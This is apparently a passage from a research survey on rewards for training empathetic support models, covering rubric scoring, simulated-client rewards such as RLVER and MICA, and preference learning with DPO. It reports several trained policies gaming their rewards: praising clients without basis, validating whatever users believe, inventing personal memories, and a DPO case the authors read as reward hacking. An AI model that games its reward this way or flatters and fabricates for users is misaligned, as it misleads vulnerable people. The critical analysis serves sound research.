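| Reply | Names the hurt (+2) | Invites another explanation (+2) | Judges the friend (−1) | Standard formula | Credit for avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
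| Gently questions | Yes | Yes | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soothes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "Okay." | No | No | No | 0 | 0.20 |
| "Your friend is awful." | No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Under the standard formula, "Okay." and "Your friend is awful" both score 0. If a weak policy mostly produces replies like these, it can't learn that judging the friend is worse than saying nothing useful. The variant separates the two, but does so by giving "Okay." a fifth of the maximum reward for not doing anything wrong.

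Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad replies more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge gives scores between 0 and 1 instead of answering yes or no. It gives 0.9 to replies that name the hurt and 0.1 to those that don't. Inviting another explanation is harder to recognise, so the judge gives 0.6 to replies that do this and 0.4 to those that don't. Replies that meet a criterion always score higher, but naming the hurt adds 0.8 to the score while inviting another explanation adds only 0.2. Training would therefore favour the skill that is easier to recognise.

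Yes-or-no scoring avoids this problem but treats a clumsy reflection and an excellent one alike. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* proposes a compromise that keeps graded scores within a limited range. It estimates a typical low and a typical high score for each group of replies, then removes differences among scores below the low or above the high.

### When good scores make up for a bad one

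When the reward is a weighted sum of criterion scores, a high score on one criterion can compensate for a low score on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that a policy can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. For example, a counselling reply might earn a high reward for being warm and well written even though it completely misunderstands the person.

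Suppose a judge scores that reply 0.9 for warmth, 0.9 for clarity and 0.1 for understanding, and gives a plainer reply 0.6 for all three. The table compares four ways of combining the scores and shows how much the first reply would gain from a small improvement in its weakest quality or in one of its strong ones.

| Method | Uneven reply (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Even reply (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Gain from raising 0.1 to 0.2 | Gain from raising one 0.9 to 1.0 |
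|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

The average ranks the uneven reply above the even one, and the other three methods reverse that order. If a GRPO group contained only these two replies, the choice of method alone would determine which one the policy learned to write.

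As the last two columns show, with the average, a small gain in warmth raises the reward as much as an equal gain in understanding, so the policy will tend to improve whichever is easier. With the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, a small gain in understanding raises the reward about 80 times as much as an equal gain in warmth.

That emphasis also makes the harmonic mean vulnerable to mistakes by the judge. If the reply deserved 0.3 for understanding and the judge gave it 0.1, the average would fall from 0.70 to 0.63, but the harmonic mean would fall from 0.54 to 0.25. A score of 0 makes the product 0, and the harmonic mean has to be set to 0 too because its formula would divide by zero. All replies that score 0 on any criterion therefore get the same reward, however good they are otherwise.

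Some failures are serious enough to justify cancelling the credit a reply earns on other criteria. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives partial credit for meeting the criteria for a good answer but cancels it if the answer contains a confirmed error of a listed kind. For a support model, developers could reserve this veto for replies that encourage self-harm and combine scores on the other criteria with an average or harmonic mean. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a milder option, in which several criteria form a group that earns credit only if the reply meets all of them. Naming the hurt and inviting another explanation could form such a group, so a reply that did only one would earn no credit for it.

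### Two rewards for empathy

*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to answer in four parts: its understanding of the user, its reasoning, a label for the user's emotion, and the reply. The reward is a weighted average, with a third for using this format, a third for choosing the correct emotion from 32 labels, and a third for the score on a rubric that covers relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with the user's persona, and safety. The training data are about 22,000 conversations built from 671 public profiles on a personality forum, with one language model playing each user and another playing an empathetic listener.

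If the rubric's five criteria count equally, empathy makes up a fifteenth of the total reward. Choosing the right label, such as "sentimental" rather than "nostalgic", then adds five times as much reward as raising the empathy score from the lowest to the highest.

A different judge model from the one used in training scored the results on the same five criteria. The untrained model with seven billion parameters scored 2.59 for empathy. Fine-tuning on the example conversations raised this to 3.74, and reinforcement learning added only 0.05. The reward for correct emotion labels barely raised their accuracy, from 66.4 to 66.5 percent. Consistency with the persona improved more, from 4.39 to 4.64.

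Three psychology experts compared replies in 160 cases and generally preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to a specialised counselling model. When the experts still disagreed after discussion, a language model made the final decision. Yuan and colleagues did not report whether the experts preferred Kardia-R1 to the version that had only been fine-tuned, so these results are little evidence of the rubric's effect.

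Rewards for emotion labels can also produce results that look better than they are. In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) trained a small model on scenes from the television series *In Treatment*. They combined rewards for text quality, relevance, empathetic content and suitable sentiment with a reward for predicting the therapist's emotion. The model's accuracy at predicting that emotion rose from 67 to 99 percent. But most of the therapists' lines in the data are labelled "neutral", so a model could score well by choosing that label nearly every time.

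Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, chose the harmonic mean because a low score on any one aspect of empathy should pull down the whole reward. They started from Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's later theory of empathy as a cycle, in which the listener understands the speaker, expresses that understanding, and the speaker feels understood. The policy writes an analysis of the person's situation and then a reply. A judge model scores the analysis for understanding (*u*), the reply for expression (*e*), and the likely effect on the person for reception (*c*). It also takes the perspective of a bystander and scores the general quality of the reply (*b*), which includes avoiding repetition and flattery. With all scores converted to a range from 0 to 1, the reward is:

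$$r=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{u}+\frac{1}{e}+\frac{1}{c}}+0.5\,(b-1)$$

The bystander's score can only reduce the reward. A perfect score subtracts nothing, and the worst subtracts 0.5. A further penalty applies to very long replies.

On the scale for understanding, an accurate analysis that stays with what the person said gets 3 out of 5. The top score requires an explanation of how the event touches the person's identity, values or deepest needs. In one example, a mother writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The untrained model calls this wonderful, while the trained model calls such moments "a little bittersweet". Wang, Zheng and colleagues consider the second reply better because the background to the message describes a "rare quiet moment", which suggests that she is tired. The MITI similarly rewards counsellors for grasping what a client has not said. But some people who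 say they are enjoying a quiet house have no hidden distress, and a policy trained this way may look for it anyway. The understanding scale guards against this only by giving the lowest score to analyses that have no basis in the text.

Training on 3,000 messages raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on an emotional intelligence benchmark, graded by a judge model, from 60.1 to 66.6. Removing one part of the reward at a time showed which parts mattered most.

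| Reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 66.6 |
| Without expression | 66.2 |
| Without reception | 65.6 |
| Without the bystander | 64.9 |
| Without understanding | 62.3 |

Expression, the quality closest to a warm tone, contributed least. Without the bystander, replies became warmer but worse at combining empathy with practical help. Every version in the table with several empathy scores combined them using the harmonic mean, so these results don't show whether it works better than a simple average.

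The starting model affected the score more than any part of the reward did. A newer model with four billion parameters scored 83.1 before this training and 85.7 after it.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also recruited 68 people online to compare replies. The participants preferred the trained model to the untrained one for empathy in 62.5 percent of comparisons on messages like those used in training, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This is some evidence that the reward captured something people value. But the participants were judging replies to other people's problems, and they might not feel understood if they received the same replies about their own.

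### Written standards for widely used assistants

Companies that run general assistants also write standards for replies to people in distress, though they reveal less about how they turn these standards into rewards. In October 2025, OpenAI described its work with more than 170 clinicians in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the assistant. It used the guides to train and test the model.

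In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The preferred reply acknowledges the user's fear but makes clear that aircraft can't do this, so the standard is to validate the feeling without endorsing the belief.

Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Even with clinical training and written guides, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT labellers. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its criteria or a formula for combining them, so outsiders can't tell whether a warm tone could compensate for a missed warning sign.

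In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025), Anthropic reported that it rewards Claude during training for appropriate replies about suicide and self-harm. It decides what is appropriate based partly on people's preferences and partly on its own description of the character it wants Claude to have, with advice from in-house experts. In tests with longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1. Anthropic judged the responses by its own standards, and the results don't show how people fared after such conversations.

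In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a long document that sets out how Claude should behave. As in Constitutional AI, Claude uses the document to rank possible replies for training. Under the constitution, Claude may provide emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It is harder to score a reply on this than on a criterion such as "names the hurt", because a single reply may not show whether the person is becoming too dependent.

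## A simulated client's reaction as the reward

Qin and colleagues combined a simulated client's emotion score with written rules about progress through a session. In RLVER, an earlier and simpler method, Wang and colleagues at Tencent used only the client's score to rate a conversation. They published the method in 2025 and at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, and several later studies build on it or test it.

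### How the client works

RLVER takes its clients from SAGE, a framework that many of the same researchers built to test how well language models respond to people's emotions. A language model creates each client from three sentences of everyday conversation and a character trait such as impatience. It generates a name, age, occupation, hobbies and way of speaking, then writes a background that covers what happened, who was in conflict with whom, and what the client has already tried.

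Every client has the stated goal of a heart-to-heart talk. Each also has one of eight hidden intentions, which the policy never sees.

| What the client secretly hopes for | Training clients |
|---|---|
| Agreement that the client is not at fault | 66 |
| Deep empathy rather than simple comfort | 64 |
| Attentive listening | 63 |
| Sincere praise for specific actions | 57 |
| Help with reflecting on the incident | 66 |
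| Critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that helps with the difficulty | 58 |

After each reply, the model playing the client works through a fixed list of questions: what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the client's goal and hidden intention, what the client is thinking now, and how the client feels about the reply. The model then raises or lowers the emotion score by up to 10 points. As in Qin and colleagues' simulator, the score covers both mood and engagement.

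Next, the model writes the client's answer in a tone that suits the new score. The client says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it falls very low. Otherwise the conversation continues until it reaches the turn limit.

Suppose two clients send the message about the party. One secretly wants help reflecting on what happened, and the other secretly wants agreement that they did nothing wrong. Both start with a score of 50 and, to keep the example simple, receive the same four replies. The scores are invented.

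| Policy's reply | Score of the client who wants to reflect | Score of the client who wants agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Names the hurt of finding out from photos | 56 | 56 |
| Says the client deserves better friends | 52 | 65 |
| Asks what else might explain the party | 61 | 58 |
| Asks how the client now feels about the angry message | 69 | 52 |
| **Reward** | **0.69** | **0.52** |

The policy isn't told which client it is talking to, so it has to infer this from the client's answers. In principle, this teaches it to adapt to the person. But it can also score fairly well with replies that please most clients, whatever they secretly hope for.

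RLVER trains something closer to a good companion than to a therapist, because it instructs the policy to act as a friend who is good at making people feel better, and to improve the client's mood or bring the two of them closer. SAGE's clients are also looking for support in a social conversation, not for professional counselling.

### Higher scores, but not from stricter clients

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 simulated clients and tested it on 100 new ones. Their best version, trained with PPO and written reasoning, raised the average score from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of failed conversations, in which the client's score ended below 10, fell from 76 to 9 percent, and the share that reached the maximum score rose from 2 to 42 percent.

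This put the small model level with GPT-4o (79.9) and close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4). The comparison favours the small model because DeepSeek-V3 played the clients in both training and testing. The small model had been trained with these simulated clients for hundreds of steps, while the commercial models had no such training and were given only a short general prompt.

The trained model improved less in casual conversations, from 37.8 to 62.1. These conversations also used SAGE clients but were not about emotional problems. The model's mathematics score barely changed (77.8 to 76.6).

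Wang and colleagues also built a stricter client that must never reveal its hidden intention and responds well only to replies that address it. When they showed both kinds of client the same replies, the usual client's score rose after 52 percent of them and the strict client's after 33 percent. They then trained the policy with each kind of client and tested it with both.

| Client used in training | Written reasoning | Score with the usual client | Score with the strict client |
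|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Usual | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Strict | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Strict | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the strict client gave worse results, even in tests with the strict client. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak policy rarely gets a positive reaction from a strict client, so it gets little feedback about what to do more of. The policy even got worse at offering solutions, probably because few conversations reached the point where advice was welcome.

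Many real clients are also reserved and don't say what they hope for, so making simulated clients more realistic in this respect may make them a poor source of reward, at least for a small model at the start of training.

### What the policy learned to say

A language model labelled the support strategies in the policy's replies throughout training. Praise became much more common, and what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy became about eight times as common in their best version. Advice and analysis of the client's problem stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the policy's replies moved from the solution end to about +4.

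Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy moved from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They point out that the best version didn't raise its score simply by writing more, since its replies were at first shorter than those of the version without written reasoning. They also report that advice lowered the client's score by about 4 points at the start of training but raised it slightly by the end. In their view, the policy had learned when to give advice rather than just to avoid it.

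The evidence that advice improved is open to doubt because it comes from the client's emotion score, which the policy was trained to raise. Another reason for doubt is that the policy mostly learned praise and empathy, although exactly half of the 500 training clients had a hidden hope for reflection, analysis or advice. Wang and colleagues describe the usual client as receptive to general encouragement even when it misses the client's goal. If so, the policy could earn good rewards by encouraging everyone. However, the main strategy categories don't include questions, so these figures might not show whether the policy helped clients reflect by asking good questions.

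The category of deep empathy is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes agreeing with the client's view and telling a story about the supporter's own life. The labelling instructions give the example of a supporter who recalls crying under the quilt in the last year of high school. A language model has no such memories, so it would have to make them up. In a sample conversation, the version without written reasoning tells the client, "We can grab a bite later too if you want".

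In another sample conversation, the best version of the policy talks to a client whose boss has rejected an idea for lacking depth. The client secretly hopes for sincere praise. The policy replies that ideas based on solid expertise deserve a fair chance and calls the client's behaviour leadership. This may well make the client feel better, but the praise has almost no basis because the policy never asks what the idea was.

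### What "verifiable" means here

Wang and colleagues call the emotion scores deterministic, meaning that the same client and the same conversation should always produce the same score. This consistency is useful for training, but the scores could still be consistently too high or too low. To find out whether a score of 69 is correct, researchers would have to compare it with how real people feel after such a conversation.

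The written reasoning behind each score lets a developer see why the score fell, for example because the simulated client felt lectured. But the same model produces both the score and the explanation, and both could be wrong about how a real person would react.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that SAGE's scores correlate strongly with the Barrett-Lennard inventory and with ratings of empathy in individual replies, which suggests that the scores can distinguish better from worse models. As with therapists' rating scales, though, a correlation found among models that were not trained to raise the score may not hold for a model trained to raise it.

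The client's reaction also depends on a written objective. People wrote general instructions for the language model that writes each client's background, and these require it to specify which kinds of reply will raise the client's emotion and which will lower it. The model that updates the score then uses this description, so each client in effect has a small rubric that the policy can't see.

In those general instructions, the client's goal is to "satisfy your emotional value through talking". A developer could instead tell the client to care about being able to face the friend next week, and the same conversation might then get a very different score. Developers who use a simulated client therefore still have to decide what good support is.

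### Credit for single replies

RLVER's reward applies to a whole conversation. In the party example, the score fell when the client who wants to reflect was told that they deserve better friends, but the conversation still received a reward of 0.69. GRPO gives that reply the same credit as the replies that helped. PPO's value model can correct for this only to the extent that it predicts the final score well.

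GRPO can compare several replies to one message, but support conversations diverge after the first reply. By the third turn, each version of the client has heard different things and said different things back. *MICA* avoids the problem by measuring how much each reply changes the client's needs. Its clients come from a test environment by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, which treats support as a process that unfolds over a conversation. A judge model updates the three coordinates of the client's needs after each reply. Their distance from zero, and the reward for reply *t*, are:

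$$\phi_t=\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}\qquad\qquad r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t$$

Rewarding a short distance directly would give too much credit to a poor reply near the end of a conversation that had gone well. Rewarding the change avoids this. But a good question may upset a client before it helps, so MICA also adds up the rewards from each reply to the end of the conversation:

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

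The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later progress gets. Suppose γ is 1 and a client starts at a distance of 10.

| Reply | Distance afterwards | Immediate reward | Reward from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the hurt | 7 | +3 | 6 |
| Questions the client's interpretation | 8 | −1 | 3 |
| Helps plan a talk with the friend | 4 | +4 | 4 |

The question has a negative immediate reward but a positive total reward, because progress followed it. The formula gives the question the same credit whether it made that progress possible or merely came before it.

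MICA turns a reply's total and its immediate reward into separate advantages. It compares the total with the totals at the same turn in other conversations that began from the same starting point, because totals vary systematically from turn to turn. It compares the immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all replies in these conversations, at every turn. The final advantage is a weighted average of the two.

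MICA raised the EMPA score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 68.9 to 84.2, while GRPO with one reward per conversation reached 73.6. An algorithm that used the reward for each turn but not MICA's way of combining the comparisons reached 78.3, so both parts of the method seem to help. The gains were much smaller outside the training environment. The model's score rose from 56.5 to 58.2 on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, and from 74.0 to 75.7 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence.

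### Turning reactions into criticism

In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present RAPO, a method that uses the client's reaction to produce written criticism as well as a score. The criticism is meant to explain what was wrong with a reply. Even when each reply gets its own score, a low one could mean that the advice came too early or that the reply dismissed the client's feelings.

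GPT-4o first reads complete support conversations and picks out turns where the supporter's reply changed the person's emotional state or the direction of the conversation. Training uses only these turns, which removes many stock expressions of sympathy. At each turn, the policy writes a group of replies, and a simulated client reacts to each one. A reward model then reads all the replies and reactions together, ranks them, and gives each a score and a critique. Standard GRPO then trains the policy on the scores.

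RAPO also trains on the critique of the worst reply. Suppose that reply tells the person to forget about the party, the client answers "So I'm just being silly?", and the critique explains that the reply dismissed the hurt. The policy processes its own reply again, this time with the client's answer and the critique added to its input. The word "forget" will probably now seem less likely to the policy. Training moves the policy's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards these corrected ones. For a message *x*, a reply *a* and feedback *f*, it reduces this sum over the tokens of the reply:

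$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x,a_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,a_{<t})\right)$$

Here *a*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part of the reply before token *t*. The policy therefore gets a separate correction for each token, unlike in basic GRPO.

RAPO improved scores modestly on EmoHarbor, an interactive benchmark scored from 1 to 5. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score rose from 2.10 to 2.27, and a Llama model's rose from 2.99 to 3.04. Ordinary GRPO lowered the two scores to 2.02 and 2.59, so RAPO looks better when compared with GRPO than with the original models. The rating for improving the user's mood, which a method based on users' reactions should affect most, rose by only 0.05 for each model. GPT-5 scored 3.83 overall without this training.

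Ye and colleagues argue that fixed rubrics reward "hallucinated empathy", such as repeated sympathetic templates that leave the person unmoved. A simulated client's reaction may show when a reply is hollow. But RAPO still relies on one language model to generate the client's reaction and a second to judge which reaction is best, and either could come to favour a new set of templates.

### Hostile clients and different judges

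SAGE's clients are mostly honest and willing to talk. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) built six kinds of adversarial conversation for *Can You Break RLVER?*, with clients who gaslight the model, escalate the conflict or press for unconditional validation. They ran 480 conversations with RLVER models and untrained ones.

The RLVER model trained with PPO and written reasoning scored 0.963 out of 1, and an untrained model of the same size scored 0.761. None of the trained model's conversations collapsed, and it detected the clients' hidden intentions 47 percent more often. RLVER's gains therefore don't depend on clients being cooperative. However, the untrained model's score is far above the 13.3 out of 100 that Wang and colleagues measured. If the scales are comparable, these clients were easier to please than the original ones, despite their hostile behaviour.

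S K and colleagues also measured how consistently the models tracked the client's emotional state, separately from how much they improved it. The trained and untrained models did not differ significantly on this measure. They caution that this finding concerns only what is visible in conversations with this family of simulators, not the models' internal understanding. Still, the result fits the worry that a model can learn to make clients feel understood without getting better at following how they feel.

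*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method for writing a new rubric for every turn. It also provides a broader check by testing RLVER and a reproduction of MICA, both based on Qwen2.5-7B, with three newer judge models. SentientBench is the benchmark built on SAGE clients, and EQBench3 tests emotional intelligence through role-play and analysis of conversations.

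| Benchmark | Judge | Untrained | RLVER | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 79.0 |
| SentientBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 83.5 |
| SentientBench | GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| EQBench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 51.5 |
| EQBench3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 |
| EQBench3 | GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 35.1 |
| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 52.1 |
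| EMPA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 28.1 |
| EMPA | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 25.4 |

On its own benchmark, RLVER scores well above the untrained model with all three judges. On EQBench3, the two models differ by no more than the variation between repeated runs. On EMPA, RLVER scores higher than the untrained model when DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the judge and slightly lower with the other two.

DeepSeek-V3 played the clients during RLVER's training, but RLVER's gain on SentientBench was largest with Gemini as the judge. That result doesn't support the explanation that the policy learned to give replies that DeepSeek models in particular score highly. The policy may instead have learned to handle SAGE's clients and the kinds of things they hope for, which would help less on tests built differently.

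RLVER's scores on SentientBench are also lower than the original 79.2, but the reason is unclear. The benchmark's result is the client's own emotion score, so changing the judge probably changes part of the client too. The paper calls the three models judges but doesn't specify whether they also wrote the clients' messages. If they did, both the conversations and the scoring differed between judges, and the table can't separate the two effects. The same uncertainty applies to EMPA, which also uses a simulated client.

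MICA did better than RLVER in every row, including on the benchmark built on RLVER's clients. That suggests some of what it learned carries over to other kinds of simulated client. But on EMPA, whose environment MICA trained in, its lead over the untrained model shrank from 37 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to about 2 with GPT-5.5.

Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology also chose the best of three replies to messages from 50 support conversations. They picked the model trained with changing rubrics 51.5 percent of the time, RLVER 24.6 percent and MICA 23.9 percent. MICA's large benchmark lead over RLVER disappeared in this comparison. However, the judges saw only single replies, while MICA's training aims at progress over a whole conversation. The untrained model that RLVER and MICA started from was not among the choices, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have preferred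 either one to it.

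## Reward models learned from people's preferences

A learned reward model is trained on people's choices between replies, whereas written criteria and simulated clients both start from somebody's description of good support. People don't have to explain their choices, so the model can learn to reward qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric. However, it can also learn to reward replies that agree with the user.

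### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs one number for a whole reply instead of a probability for each possible next token. To train it on preference pairs, developers need a formula that connects two such numbers with a choice. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which can also estimate the strength of sports teams from the results of their matches. For a message *x*, a preferred reply *y_w* and a rejected reply *y_l*, it gives the probability of the choice as:

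$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. To do so, it minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the soothing reply about the party a score of 2 and the questioning reply a score of 1. It predicts that 73 percent of people will choose the soothing reply, because σ(2 − 1) is 0.73. If a labeller chooses the soothing reply, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chooses the questioning reply, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the reply that wasn't chosen, so choosing the questioning reply changes them almost three times as much as choosing the soothing one.

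The model's prediction of which reply a labeller will prefer depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so a high score doesn't show that a reply is good in itself. If both replies to a person in crisis are dangerous, the labeller still has to pick one, and the model learns to score that one higher.

The gap also reflects how many people prefer a reply rather than how strongly they prefer it. The gap would be 1 even if 73 percent slightly preferred soothing and the other 27 percent found it unbearable. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to soothe almost every time, because a small β magnifies even a mild difference in reward.

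### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a reward model or using reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward *r*, the policy that maximises the usual objective is:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

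*Z(x)* is a constant for each message that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both replies to a message, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy and the starting model:

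$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In effect, a reply's reward is how much more probable it is under the policy than under the starting model. Before training, the two models are identical, so both replies have a reward of zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves the probability of the other, the loss falls to 0.63.

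DPO takes less compute and is more stable than reinforcement learning, but in its basic form the policy learns only from replies collected beforehand, often from other models. No one scores the new replies the policy writes as it changes. The paper that introduced DPO left open how over-optimisation would appear in this setting.

### A dataset checked by psychotherapists

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built PsychoCounsel-Preference, a large set of preference pairs for counselling. They collected 26,483 client messages, on topics from anxiety to family conflict, and had four language models from a pool of 20 reply to each.

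GPT-4o, rather than psychotherapists, judged the replies, scoring each from 1 to 5 on each of seven principles. The researchers wrote these principles with professors of social work and psychiatry. The principles cover empathy, relevance, clarity, safety, self-exploration, autonomy and sensitivity to how ready the client is to change. Two replies became a training pair if their average scores differed by at least one point, which gave 34,329 pairs.

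Two psychotherapists then checked 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 87 percent and with GPT-4o's labels on 92 and 85 percent. This suggests the labels match professional judgement fairly well when the difference between replies is large. The researchers had removed pairs with similar scores, so the check provides little evidence about harder comparisons, such as between a reply that soothes and one that questions.

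A reward model trained on these pairs agreed with about 98 percent of the labels in a held-out set, a higher rate than the therapists had in their own sample. The model may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles, including the parts therapists disagree with.

The researchers trained two Llama models with both ordinary DPO on the fixed pairs and a method they call iterative DPO. In each round of iterative DPO, the policy generated eight replies to each message, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on these new pairs. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' replies with its own. The table shows how often it chose the Llama model's reply.

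| Model | Length of replies | Untrained | DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Free | 28.5% | 58.5% | 69.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | Similar to GPT-4o's | 15.0% | 37.0% | 46.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | Free | 29.3% | 72.9% | 87.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | Similar to GPT-4o's | 18.5% | 49.3% | 77.0% |

Longer replies account for part of the success. The larger model trained with ordinary DPO easily beat GPT-4o when reply length was unrestricted, but only matched it when replies were of similar length. The model trained with iterative DPO still clearly beat GPT-4o at similar length.

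GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, which favours a policy trained to match its preferences. The two therapists, whose judgements are more independent, compared 200 pairs of replies. They also preferred the best Llama model to GPT-4o overall, but found the Llama model's unrestricted replies less clear.

In a separate comparison, the win rates of models trained on the fixed pairs rose and then fell as training continued. Zhang, Eack and Chen interpret this as a sign of reward hacking, which would mean that reward hacking can occur even without a reward model. Performance was steadier when the pairs came from the policy's own replies.

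In one of their sample messages, a person says they have feared that people were trying to poison them and that family members would kill them, and suspects that this is more than anxiety. The trained model's reply acknowledges the distress, asks about other symptoms and offers techniques for reducing anxiety. The researchers prefer it to GPT-4o's reply because it is warmer and more detailed, but neither reply suggests a medical assessment. The researchers intend the model to draft suggestions for therapists, who would review each one before a client sees it.

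### A dataset modelled on clients

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah Salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 335 people who had experienced a mental disorder in the past two years, 124 of them university students. Participants described their diagnoses, treatment and views on AI, and rated how much they valued empathy, active listening, trust, autonomy and support for self-motivated change. Of the participants, 62.7 percent put empathy first, though all five qualities averaged above 4 out of 5.

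GPT-5 ranked the replies for the training data in place of the survey respondents. The researchers turned 150 survey responses into personas for GPT-5 to play, 100 for training and 50 for testing. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit, and 50 personas ranked the replies on each criterion. For each post, the replies with the best and worst totals became a preference pair. The researchers added safety as a sixth criterion because the survey had not covered it.

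They trained a separate reward model for each criterion, then combined the criteria in an extension of DPO for several objectives, called MODPO. In its simplest version, the policy trains on pairs ranked by empathy, while a safety reward model *s* adjusts the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_e}\,\Delta-\frac{w_s}{w_e}\big[s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big]\right)$$

Here Δ is the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, and *w_e* and *w_s* are the weights of empathy and safety. Suppose the weights are equal and training is just starting, so Δ is 0. If the more empathetic reply scores one point lower on safety, the loss is 0.31 and the policy gets a weak push towards that reply. If it scores one point higher, the loss is 1.31 and the push is almost three times as strong.

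The researchers compared this method with several others on 600 new posts, again with GPT-5 playing the clients. The table gives each model's average win rate against all the other models tested, including GPT-4o and the untrained model.

| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Merging an empathy model with a safety model | 52.5% | 58.4% |
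| One loss for both sets of pairs | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| MODPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |

Training on empathy alone produced the most empathetic model but missed much of the possible gain in safety. The model trained with MODPO scored 16 points lower on empathy and about 15 points higher on safety.

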